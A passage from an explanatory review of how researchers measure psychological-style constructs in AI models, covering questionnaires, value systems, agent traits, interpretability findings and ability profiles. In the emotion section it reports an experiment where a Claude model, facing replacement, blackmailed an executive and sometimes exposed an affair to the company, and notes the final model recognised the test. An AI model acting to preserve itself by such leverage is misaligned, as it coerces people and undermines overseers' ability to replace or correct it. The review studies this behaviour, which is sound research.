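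Recent models' answers also have some structure of their own. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models, and one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this component agreed more with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and less with socially desirable statements. A general tendency to agree can't fully explain this pattern, because it would raise agreement with both kinds of statement. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, answers to many of the statements about inner experiences varied less from model to model.

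This component has no obvious human counterpart, since people hardly differ in whether they say they have experiences. It is also only partly understood. Human ratings of the statements' meaning explained 22% of the variation in how strongly each statement was related to the component. Nobody has shown that the component predicts what models do outside questionnaires.

Models can reproduce the human pattern when they imitate people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models simulating particular individuals often reached configural invariance with humans on the Big Five, sometimes after a few statements were removed. This is useful for simulating surveys, but it is evidence about the simulated people more than about the model.

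### Is it an error to use human tests?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might read zero, but that would not mean the robot was dead. They call it an ontological error to interpret a model's score as a measurement of the human trait without first validating the test for models.

They give two reasons. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a model does not belong to that population. The trait itself may also not apply to models, because psychologists developed it to describe creatures with bodies and social lives. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a Big Five questionnaire 100 times, the statement about being inventive loaded only 0.25 on openness, so openness explained about 6% of the variation in answers to that statement instead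 of 36%. Like the work of Peereboom and colleagues, this example has the weakness of treating one model as a population.

Their criticism of average scores is stronger. Human averages on the Big Five are often close to 3 on a five-point scale, and a model that always chose the same option would also average about 3 if half the items were reverse-scored. A "human-like" average is therefore poor evidence that a model has a personality. A good test would be one the model could easily fail if it lacked the trait.

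"Ontological error" is too strong a label for the argument. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that we cannot prove models lack personality, and can only check whether a theory of personality explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. The mistake they identify is drawing a conclusion without enough evidence, and better evidence could correct that.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to look for the dimensions along which models actually vary, so their argument is not against constructs in AI generally. Some traits that matter in people, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models, and other traits may describe models well but be meaningless for people. They expect the work to take time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was more than short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to establish that the two were distinct. But researchers who study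 models have an advantage, because they can change a model's training or prompt and see whether the measurement changes as their theory predicts.

### Values from what models write

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, attempted to build constructs of this kind. Their starting point was an old idea in psychology, that people develop words for the differences between them that matter. Earlier researchers collected such words from dictionaries. Ye and colleagues collected them from text that language models had written, in four steps:

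1. One language model picked out expressions of value from the text, and another named the values behind them.
2. The team removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent term.
3. They measured how strongly 33 models supported each value by analysing what the models wrote, without asking the models to rate themselves. Each model answered under 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values, which gave 693 "subjects".
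4. Principal component analysis reduced the values to five factors.

| Factor | Values with high loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | 0.72 |

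The models' values can be compared with the ten in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which include security, tradition and benevolence and form four broader groups. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones close together and conflicting ones opposite. The models' values also fitted a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, much as openness to change is opposite conservation in Schwartz's theory. The clearest difference is rationality, which corresponds to none of Schwartz's ten values.

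Ye and colleagues then tested which system described models better. They also used each system to predict which of two models was safer, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Five new factors | Schwartz's four groups | Schwartz's ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
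| Accuracy in predicting the safer model | 87% ± 9 | 81% ± 15 | 74% ± 16 |

Models that scored high on social responsibility, rule-following and rationality tended to be safer, while those that scored high on risk-taking and self-competence tended to be less safe. When the team trained a model towards values inferred from human preferences, the model also scored slightly better on harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13).

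These results favour the new system, but not by much. Its fit is still poor, and on one of the two measures in the table it is slightly worse than Schwartz's. The comparison also gave it an advantage, because the value terms came from the models' text and software had to match each term to the Schwartz value closest in meaning. The safety prediction partly describes the same behaviour twice, because the team inferred the values from answers to prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. For example, a model that refuses to help with a crime shows social responsibility and also gets a good safety score. A harder test would measure values in ordinary conversations and predict safety from those.

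### Questionnaires written for models

If human vocabulary were the main problem with self-reports, a questionnaire about things models do should work better. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors were internally consistent (alphas of at least 0.93), reappeared when Contreras split the data in half, and were distinct from the Big Five.

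They hardly predicted behaviour, however. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with these ratings at 0.09 on average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Unreliable ratings don't explain this mismatch, since people's ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63 with those of a panel of language models.

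Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language models but only 0.18 with ratings from people. A developer who used only AI raters might have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire was valid.

Designing constructs for AI is not enough if they are measured poorly. The study sampled behaviour with only 20 prompts, which may have been too few to bring out some of the traits. But more prompts seem unlikely to fix the guardedness questionnaire, because its scores were slightly negatively related to guarded behaviour.

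### When self-reports predict behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts weakly, with a correlation that rarely exceeds 0.20, according to Kocielnik, Han and colleagues in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). People's stated intentions to do a specific thing are much better predictors of whether they do it, with a correlation of about 0.47. An earlier paper, *The Personality Illusion* (2025), had found that models' personality scores predicted their behaviour poorly, but it used broad traits. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted to know whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better.

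They took the questions from the Theory of Planned Behaviour, a psychological theory on which intentions depend on a person's attitude, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. A Big Five questionnaire might ask whether the model is cautious. The specific one asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game. Eleven models answered both kinds of questionnaire and did four tasks:

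- risk-taking: choosing how many cards to turn over when some bring losses
- sycophancy: answering a moral dilemma, seeing someone disagree, and answering again
- honesty: answering factual questions, stating confidence in the answers, and then reconsidering it
- implicit bias: sorting words in a test of stereotyped associations

The team varied each model's settings, such as its temperature and system prompt, and checked whether its behaviour changed along with its answers. The table shows the average within-model correlation between behaviour and attitude for the honesty task, and between behaviour and intention for the other tasks.

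| Task | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an overall average of 0.40. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Questions about the specific behaviour therefore predicted it better than broad traits did, as they do in people.

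Some of this advantage may come from suggestion. The specific questionnaires came in opposite versions, such as one about avoiding losses and one about seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read about. A Big Five questionnaire contains no policy to adopt. Suggestion would also explain why the correlation for sycophancy vanished in separate conversations. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two arrangements (correlation 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02). Asking a model whether it will defer to other people can change whether it does, so a safety test could be badly misleading if the model is questioned first and then observed in the same conversation.

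The honesty results are the best evidence that specific self-reports can reflect something lasting. For implicit bias, however, stronger stated intentions to be unbiased went with more stereotyped associations, whether or not the two were measured in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suspect that safety training changed models' statements about bias more than their associations.

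Only two of the eleven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, had clearly positive correlations overall in separate conversations. Giving the other nine models characters to play generally made their self-reports more consistent but didn't bring their behaviour into line with those reports, and for honesty it lowered the correlation from 0.53 to 0.38. A company that gave its chatbot a cautious persona might therefore find that it reliably called itself cautious but took the same risks as before.

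Contreras used constructs made for models but asked about general tendencies, and the answers predicted little. Kocielnik and colleagues used a human theory but asked about particular tasks, and got better results. This could mean that specific questions matter more than whether the construct is human, but the studies also differed in design. Contreras compared different models in separate conversations, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself and got their best results in shared conversations. A fair comparison would give the same models specific and general questions about the same AI behaviour, such as refusing medical questions, and observe that behaviour in a new conversation.

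### Traits from what agents do

Researchers can also avoid self-reports. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 records of AI agents doing tasks such as programming and research, and analysed 27,803 of them from 80 models. They measured 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, they kept the 79 features that were stable for a model, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six factors, which the team named only afterwards: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

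The factors barely correlated with the models' Big Five scores. The energetic factor correlated with self-reported extraversion at 0.07 and the planful factor with conscientiousness at 0.12, and neither correlation was statistically significant. In people, self-reported traits usually correlate with matching behaviour at about 0.30, according to Zhao and colleagues.

The factors' names can still be misleading. A model scores high on "responsible" if it uses words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks", so "polite" might be a better name. Someone choosing an agent for its sense of responsibility could easily pick the wrong one, especially since the factor correlated at −0.31 with success on tasks.

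Planfulness looks more useful. Planful models write out their next action at almost every step, and they succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.38). But newer models were also more planful (0.42) and are generally better at these tasks, so planning may not be why the planful models succeeded more often. Researchers could test this by having the same model write out its plans at every step in some runs and not in others.

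## Constructs found inside the network

Two models may give the same answers by different methods, and a model may fail at a task it has the means to do. Yetman (2024) therefore argues in *Representation in Large Language Models* that benchmarks alone cannot settle what a model represents internally. Researchers can also look inside a network, where they can read and change any of the numbers that make up its activity.

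### Finding a pattern and changing it

Researchers often start with a set of examples when they search a network for constructs. They might run the network on a thousand cheerful film reviews and a thousand gloomy ones, average its activity over each group, and subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that gives the average difference in activity between the two groups. In other searches, they look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out a computation.

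A direction can track cheerfulness perfectly and still make no difference to what the network does. To find out, researchers change it. If *h* is the network's activity and *v* is the direction, scaled to a length of 1, they can remove the direction or strengthen it:

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Suppose the activity is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0). Removing the direction leaves (0, 4), and strengthening it by 2 gives (5, 4). If removing the direction stops the network from distinguishing cheerful reviews from gloomy ones but doesn't worsen its grammar, it contributes to classifying reviews by mood.

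Intervening on a network gives better evidence for an explanation than a correlation between benchmark scores, because it compares the network with itself, on the same input and after the same training. The result therefore concerns a process within one model and cannot come from differences between models.

Interventions can still mislead, because a large change may push the network's activity into a state that never occurs in normal use, and a direction may represent other properties besides the one researchers meant to study. Researchers can strengthen a direction to show that it can affect behaviour, and remove it to find out whether the behaviour depends on it.

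### Image features that people cannot see

A well-known example of a useful construct without an obvious human counterpart comes from image recognition. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label a picture of a dog "cat". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these small changes often contain real information about cats. At the time, many researchers regarded such "adversarial examples" as a flaw in the networks.

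They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change *δ* that an adversary could make:

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, and an invisible change to an image can move it by 0.5 in either direction. The feature is useful because it helps to tell cats from dogs, but it is not robust, because an adversary can lower the average for cats to −0.3 and raise the average for dogs to 0.3, so that the feature points to the wrong animal.

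To test whether non-robust features were enough for classification, the team built a misleading training set:

1. They took an image, such as a dog, and picked a target class, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image very slightly, until an ordinary network classified it as a cat.
3. They labelled the altered image "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels.

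In one version they picked the target class at random. In another they used a fixed rule, so all dogs, for instance, got the same wrong label.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

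CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most convincing result. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would have labelled real dogs as cats and got nearly everything wrong. This network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something else from the altered images that also holds for normal photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse. They built training images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes, and ordinary training on these images produced a much more resistant network. They changed the training data instead of a network's activity, but the logic is similar, because removing the other features changed the behaviour those features were supposed to explain.

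Later work questioned how foreign the features are. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless by themselves but tend to occur with visible ones, as a faint texture might with fur. If so, some of these features may be easier to interpret than they first appear, though no less predictive.

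The networks resemble human vision in content, since people and networks both name the object in a picture. They differ in mechanism, because the networks use patterns that people ignore or can't see. The role is only partly the same, because a non-robust feature helps to identify a cat, as the shape of an ear does, but an invisible change can reverse the non-robust feature's effect.

### A network that adds by rotating

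Nobody could fully explain how those image networks worked. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully explained a much smaller network, which they trained on modular addition. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as on a twelve-hour clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. They used 113 numbers instead of 12 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

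It learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On a clock with the numbers 0 to 11, each step is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°. It then combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

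sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is the position of 2. The network gives each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of its distance from that angle. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87. The network widens this gap by repeating the calculation at several frequencies, each with a different step size, and adding the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second frequency, with steps of 150°.

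| Candidate answer | Steps of 30° | Steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network used five frequencies for its 113 numbers. A single frequency would give the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, but removing any other frequency did no harm. They also found that the network computed its answers from ten directions in its activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten directions halved the network's loss (a measure of error). Removing only these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among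 the 113 answers.

After memorising its training examples, the network built the circuit for this method between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Its results on new pairs stayed poor during that time and improved suddenly only afterwards, as it shed the memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic interference", where one process in a network gets in the way of another that could do the task. A benchmark given at 9,000 passes would have suggested that the network couldn't add, even though much of the circuit was in place.

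The network's addition resembles human addition in content and, within this one task, in role, because the network correctly answers sums it has never seen. The mechanism is different, since people may picture a clock face but don't multiply sines and cosines at five frequencies. Denying that the network can add because of this difference in mechanism would be mechanistic chauvinism.

### How far does a circuit generalise?

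A circuit found in one small network may not exist in others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how networks learned different circuits for the same task when the training settings changed, and looks for a more abstract method that they might share. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) provides some evidence of generality. It found trigonometric identities again in a diffusion model (a type of network that generates images) that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

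Large language models may do modular addition differently. Llama 3.1 8B computes an ordinary sum and then converts it back into a month, a step that Nanda's circuit doesn't need because its angles wrap around automatically. Nanda and colleagues also stress that larger models use more and bigger circuits for harder tasks, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work.

The method of analysis can also create a false impression of what a network does. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally, which made their computation look messier than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this appearance came from analysing the numbers in an order that suits addition.

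A clock with seven numbers shows what the researchers had missed. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so we can multiply them by adding the exponents and looking up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they found that the network used only a few frequencies. The earlier analysis could not reveal this regularity. An internal pattern that looks alien may therefore only be one that researchers have described badly.

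### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

The network in Nanda's study solved a problem that people already understood. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for chess concepts that people did not have (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

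The researchers used no human labels. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and selects one. For each concept, the researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity along which positions in the selected continuation scored higher than those in worse ones. They favoured directions with few nonzero numbers, so that each would represent a single idea.

Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 1 in the preferred continuation, and 1 and 2 in a worse one. The concept could be high activity in the first unit or low activity in the second. If another comparison gives 4 and 5 in the preferred continuation and 2 and 3 in the worse one, low activity in the second unit no longer fits, because that unit is more active in the preferred continuation. Comparing the preferred continuation with several worse ones narrows the possibilities in this way.

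Many directions found like this could be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if another AI program improved faster at the relevant positions after seeing examples of it. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on grandmasters' games, and kept concepts with information specific to AlphaZero's games. They searched in two late layers, where activity from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than activity from human games.

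In one example, White has a strong attack against the black king, and most players would continue it by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but add that such labels tend to oversimplify.

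Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary, and with only four players it is hard to tell whether they learned particular concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style. The test with another AI program adds useful evidence because it compared the concepts with random directions, and the random directions led to no improvement.

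Teaching shows that a concept is useful to a learner. To explain AlphaZero's own moves, we would also want to know which moves it plays when the concept is stronger or weaker in the network's activity.

AlphaZero's concepts resemble human ones in content, since both concern how to choose a chess move, and in role, since both guide a plan over several moves. They differ in how they relate to other concepts. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional chess principles, and suspect that people are quicker to assume which ideas matter in a given position. The mechanism is probably different too, since AlphaZero combines its network with a systematic search through possible moves.

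The AlphaZero case is a problem for the view that a construct needs a human counterpart to explain what a model does. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, those concepts now have human counterparts. But the grandmasters' learning didn't change AlphaZero, so it can't have made the concepts any more useful for explaining its play.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activity, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It might also mean that the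 deeper layers store the same concepts in a form that is harder to read.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues identified the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 using stories the model had written, 1,200 for each emotion. To isolate what was specific to one emotion, they subtracted the average activity across all emotions and removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

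The researchers then checked that the resulting directions responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" pattern became stronger in the later layers. The user sounds equally happy in both versions, so the pattern must reflect how dangerous the situation is.

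The 171 emotion patterns were also organised much as emotions are in people. The main dimension along which they differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second at 0.66 with ratings of how intense they are. This structural resemblance is not surprising, since, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, much simpler analyses of emotion words might give a similar result.

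The best evidence that the patterns help to explain behaviour comes from changing them. When researchers strengthened the patterns for 35 emotions, the model's preferences for activities shifted more for patterns that had correlated more closely with those preferences (correlation 0.85). In another test, the model played an AI system at a company and read emails revealing that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without any intervention, the model blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Strengthening "desperate" raised the rate substantially and weakening it lowered the rate, while "calm" had the opposite effects. If any disturbance of the network increased blackmail, strengthening "calm" should have increased it too.

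These blackmail rates come from an earlier version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. When the researchers weakened "calm" as far as the experiment allowed, the model often revealed the affair to the entire company. That did not count as blackmail, so the blackmail rate understated how badly the model behaved.

Desperation therefore resembles the human emotion in role, since it makes extreme actions more likely, and in content, since similar situations trigger it. The mechanism seems different. A person's desperation can last through an afternoon of unrelated tasks, but the patterns in Claude follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. The model uses much the same patterns for itself, the user and characters in a story. It can still track a character's emotion over a long conversation by drawing on earlier text.

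Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It was right 39–83% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with about 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of its training examples. If the researchers had relied on accuracy alone, they might have reported a lasting emotional state that was an artefact of their method.

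The experiments show that changing a pattern of activity changes what Claude chooses and writes. They are not evidence for or against Claude having feelings, because the results would presumably have been the same whether or not a feeling accompanied the activity. A strong "desperate" pattern can help explain an act of blackmail even if nobody ever finds out whether Claude felt desperate. The explanation does not depend on similarity to the brain either. In the commentary *How emotions affect LLMs*, Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in language models can teach us about those in brains, but sees a use for monitoring and adjusting them in the models.

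### Do machine concepts need new words?

The search for emotions began with a list of human words, so it could only find patterns that matched those words. If Claude also had a state that strongly affected its behaviour but had no name in any human language, this method would have missed it.

Human labels can also make a pattern seem more familiar than it is. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the name encourages people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment is the same as theirs. They would instead call it something like "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet worked out.

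They also want people to be able to use such words when talking to a model. They add a new word to the model's vocabulary and use pairs of better and worse responses to adjust only the numbers that represent it, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

In one experiment, Google's Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found a randomly chosen number was only about 20%. A new word that conveyed the human concept "diverse" to the model made its guesses much more varied. The researchers also used a new word, "good_M", to get a concept from the model. They had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the best and worst of them. Gemma later gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses it wrote when asked for extremely good_M ones, compared with 3.2 when asked for ones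 that were extremely *not* good_M.

One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can combine them to describe an unfamiliar concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but expect the descriptions to be long and clumsy. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and could not form words like "houseboat".

The other cases give the objection some support. Nanda and colleagues fully described an unfamiliar way of adding in centuries-old mathematical terms. Schut and colleagues, who include Kim, taught chess concepts through examples without needing new words, though they think other fields may require them. New words are probably most useful when researchers can identify and change a pattern but can't yet describe it accurately.

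People can use the new word "good_M" to get responses that Gemma scores highly without knowing what raises the score. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that Gemma's highly good_M recipe for tiramisu was effusive and used rich language, and that Gemma refused a request for one that was not good_M. To find out what the word means, someone would have to vary enthusiasm, length and accuracy separately and see which changed the score. If enthusiasm raised the score even when the recipe was wrong, "good" would be a seriously misleading translation of "good_M".

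## How to read a model's ability profile

Suppose a housing charity wants a language model to answer tenants' questions about their leases. It has to choose between two invented models with these ability profiles:

| Ability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge of law | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

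A model's ability levels are on the same scale as the demands of questions, from 0 to 5, as in ADeLe. If a question's demand on one ability equals the model's level, and the question demands little else, the model has an even chance of answering correctly.

The charity can infer that A should be better at hard logic puzzles and B at questions of legal fact, such as how much notice a landlord must give. It can't infer that the two would be equally good at helping tenants, because few jobs draw equally on all three abilities. It also can't infer from the levels how either model reasons.

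A skill profile can save money by showing differences between models that an average score hides. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated 100 skills for 3,811 models from their answers to 9,523 questions, then used the profiles to send each question to a cheap model that was likely to get it right. This matched the accuracy of the strongest single model at 25% of the cost. A stricter setting beat the strongest model by 3.7 percentage points at 37% of the cost, because weaker models sometimes correctly answered questions that the strongest one got wrong.

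### What the numbers are relative to

A score for reasoning can be relative to other models, to a scale of demands or to a group of people.

| Relative to | What the score might mean | What could change it while the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Better than 10% of the models tested | Adding newer models |
| A scale of demands | An even chance on questions rated 4.5 | Rewriting the rubric |
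| A human group | Better than 99% of adults | Testing different people |

All three could be true of Model A at once. If 90 of the 100 models on a leaderboard had reasoning levels above 4.5, A would rank near the bottom but might still outscore almost any adult on the same questions. A factor score has the same limitation as a rank because it also depends on which models are included.

A demand level may not correspond to a fixed human percentile. By ADeLe's rule of thumb, about one person in 3,000 could answer a question at level 4.5. But in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use similar levels and explicitly do not claim that these match fixed proportions of the population. They also don't assume that level 4 is equally demanding for different abilities. If it isn't, we can compare A's reasoning with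 B's, but we can't say that A is better at reasoning than at law, and the average of 3.0 has no clear meaning.

The overall height of a profile can also be less certain than its shape. Prunty and colleagues estimate abilities with a formula that includes a constant. Raising all of a model's abilities and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. In their simulations, the estimated shapes of profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. The estimated heights correlated with the true ones at only 0.12 when each model had its own constant, but at 0.98 when all the models shared one. Two profiles from separate analyses may therefore correctly show what each model is relatively good at, but not which model is better overall.

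### Rules for combining abilities

Suppose a tenant asks whether they may sublet a room, and the question requires level 2 of all three abilities. The profiles alone do not give either model's chance of answering correctly, because we also need a rule for combining the abilities.

In a compensatory rule, a strength in one ability can offset a weakness in another. A simple version averages the differences between the model's abilities *a* and the question's demands *d*:

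*P* = *σ*([(*a*₁ − *d*₁) + … + (*a*ₖ − *d*ₖ)] / *k*)

Here *k* is the number of abilities the question requires and *σ* is the same S-shaped curve as in ADeLe's formula. For Model A the differences are 2.5, −0.5 and 1, and for Model B they are 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Both sets average 1, so both models have a 73% chance.

In a conjunctive rule, the model needs every required ability. Cognitive diagnosis models, which come from educational testing, often work this way. They estimate which skills a student has mastered instead of giving a single score. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied one called DINA:

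*η* = *α*₁^*q*₁ × … × *α*ₖ^*q*ₖ

*P* = *c*^*η* × *g*^(1 − *η*)

- *α* is 1 if the model has mastered a skill and 0 if it hasn't.
- *q* is 1 if the question requires that skill and 0 if it doesn't. Here *k* counts all the skills in the profile, and those with a *q* of 0 drop out, because any number to the power 0 counts as 1.
- *η* is therefore 1 only if the model has every required skill.
- *c* is the chance of a correct answer with all the required skills, and *g* is the chance without them.

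Suppose that, for the subletting question, a level of 2 or more counts as mastery, *c* is 0.9 and *g* is 0.2. Model A lacks the legal knowledge, so its *η* is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and its chance of answering correctly is 20%. Model B has all three skills, so its chance is 90%.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes another noncompensatory rule, which multiplies the separate chances of success for each ability. For Model A this gives 0.92 × 0.38 × 0.73, or about 26%.

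| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | 73% | 73% |
| Product of separate chances | 26% | 37% |
| Conjunctive (DINA) | 20% | 90% |

The right rule depends on the task. Careful reading could make up for ignorance of the law if the lease states the conditions for subletting, but if the answer depends on a statute that the lease doesn't mention, reasoning won't make up for not knowing that statute.

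Liu and colleagues chose the conjunctive rule because difficult mathematics problems often take several steps, each requiring its own skill. They analysed the answers of 2,765 models to 903 problems. To identify the skills each problem required, they first grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then used the models' answers to revise the assignments. For example, they assigned a problem about finding the shortest distance from a curve to the origin to "range of functions" based on its text, then added "solve equations" based on the models' answers. The solution does require solving equations.

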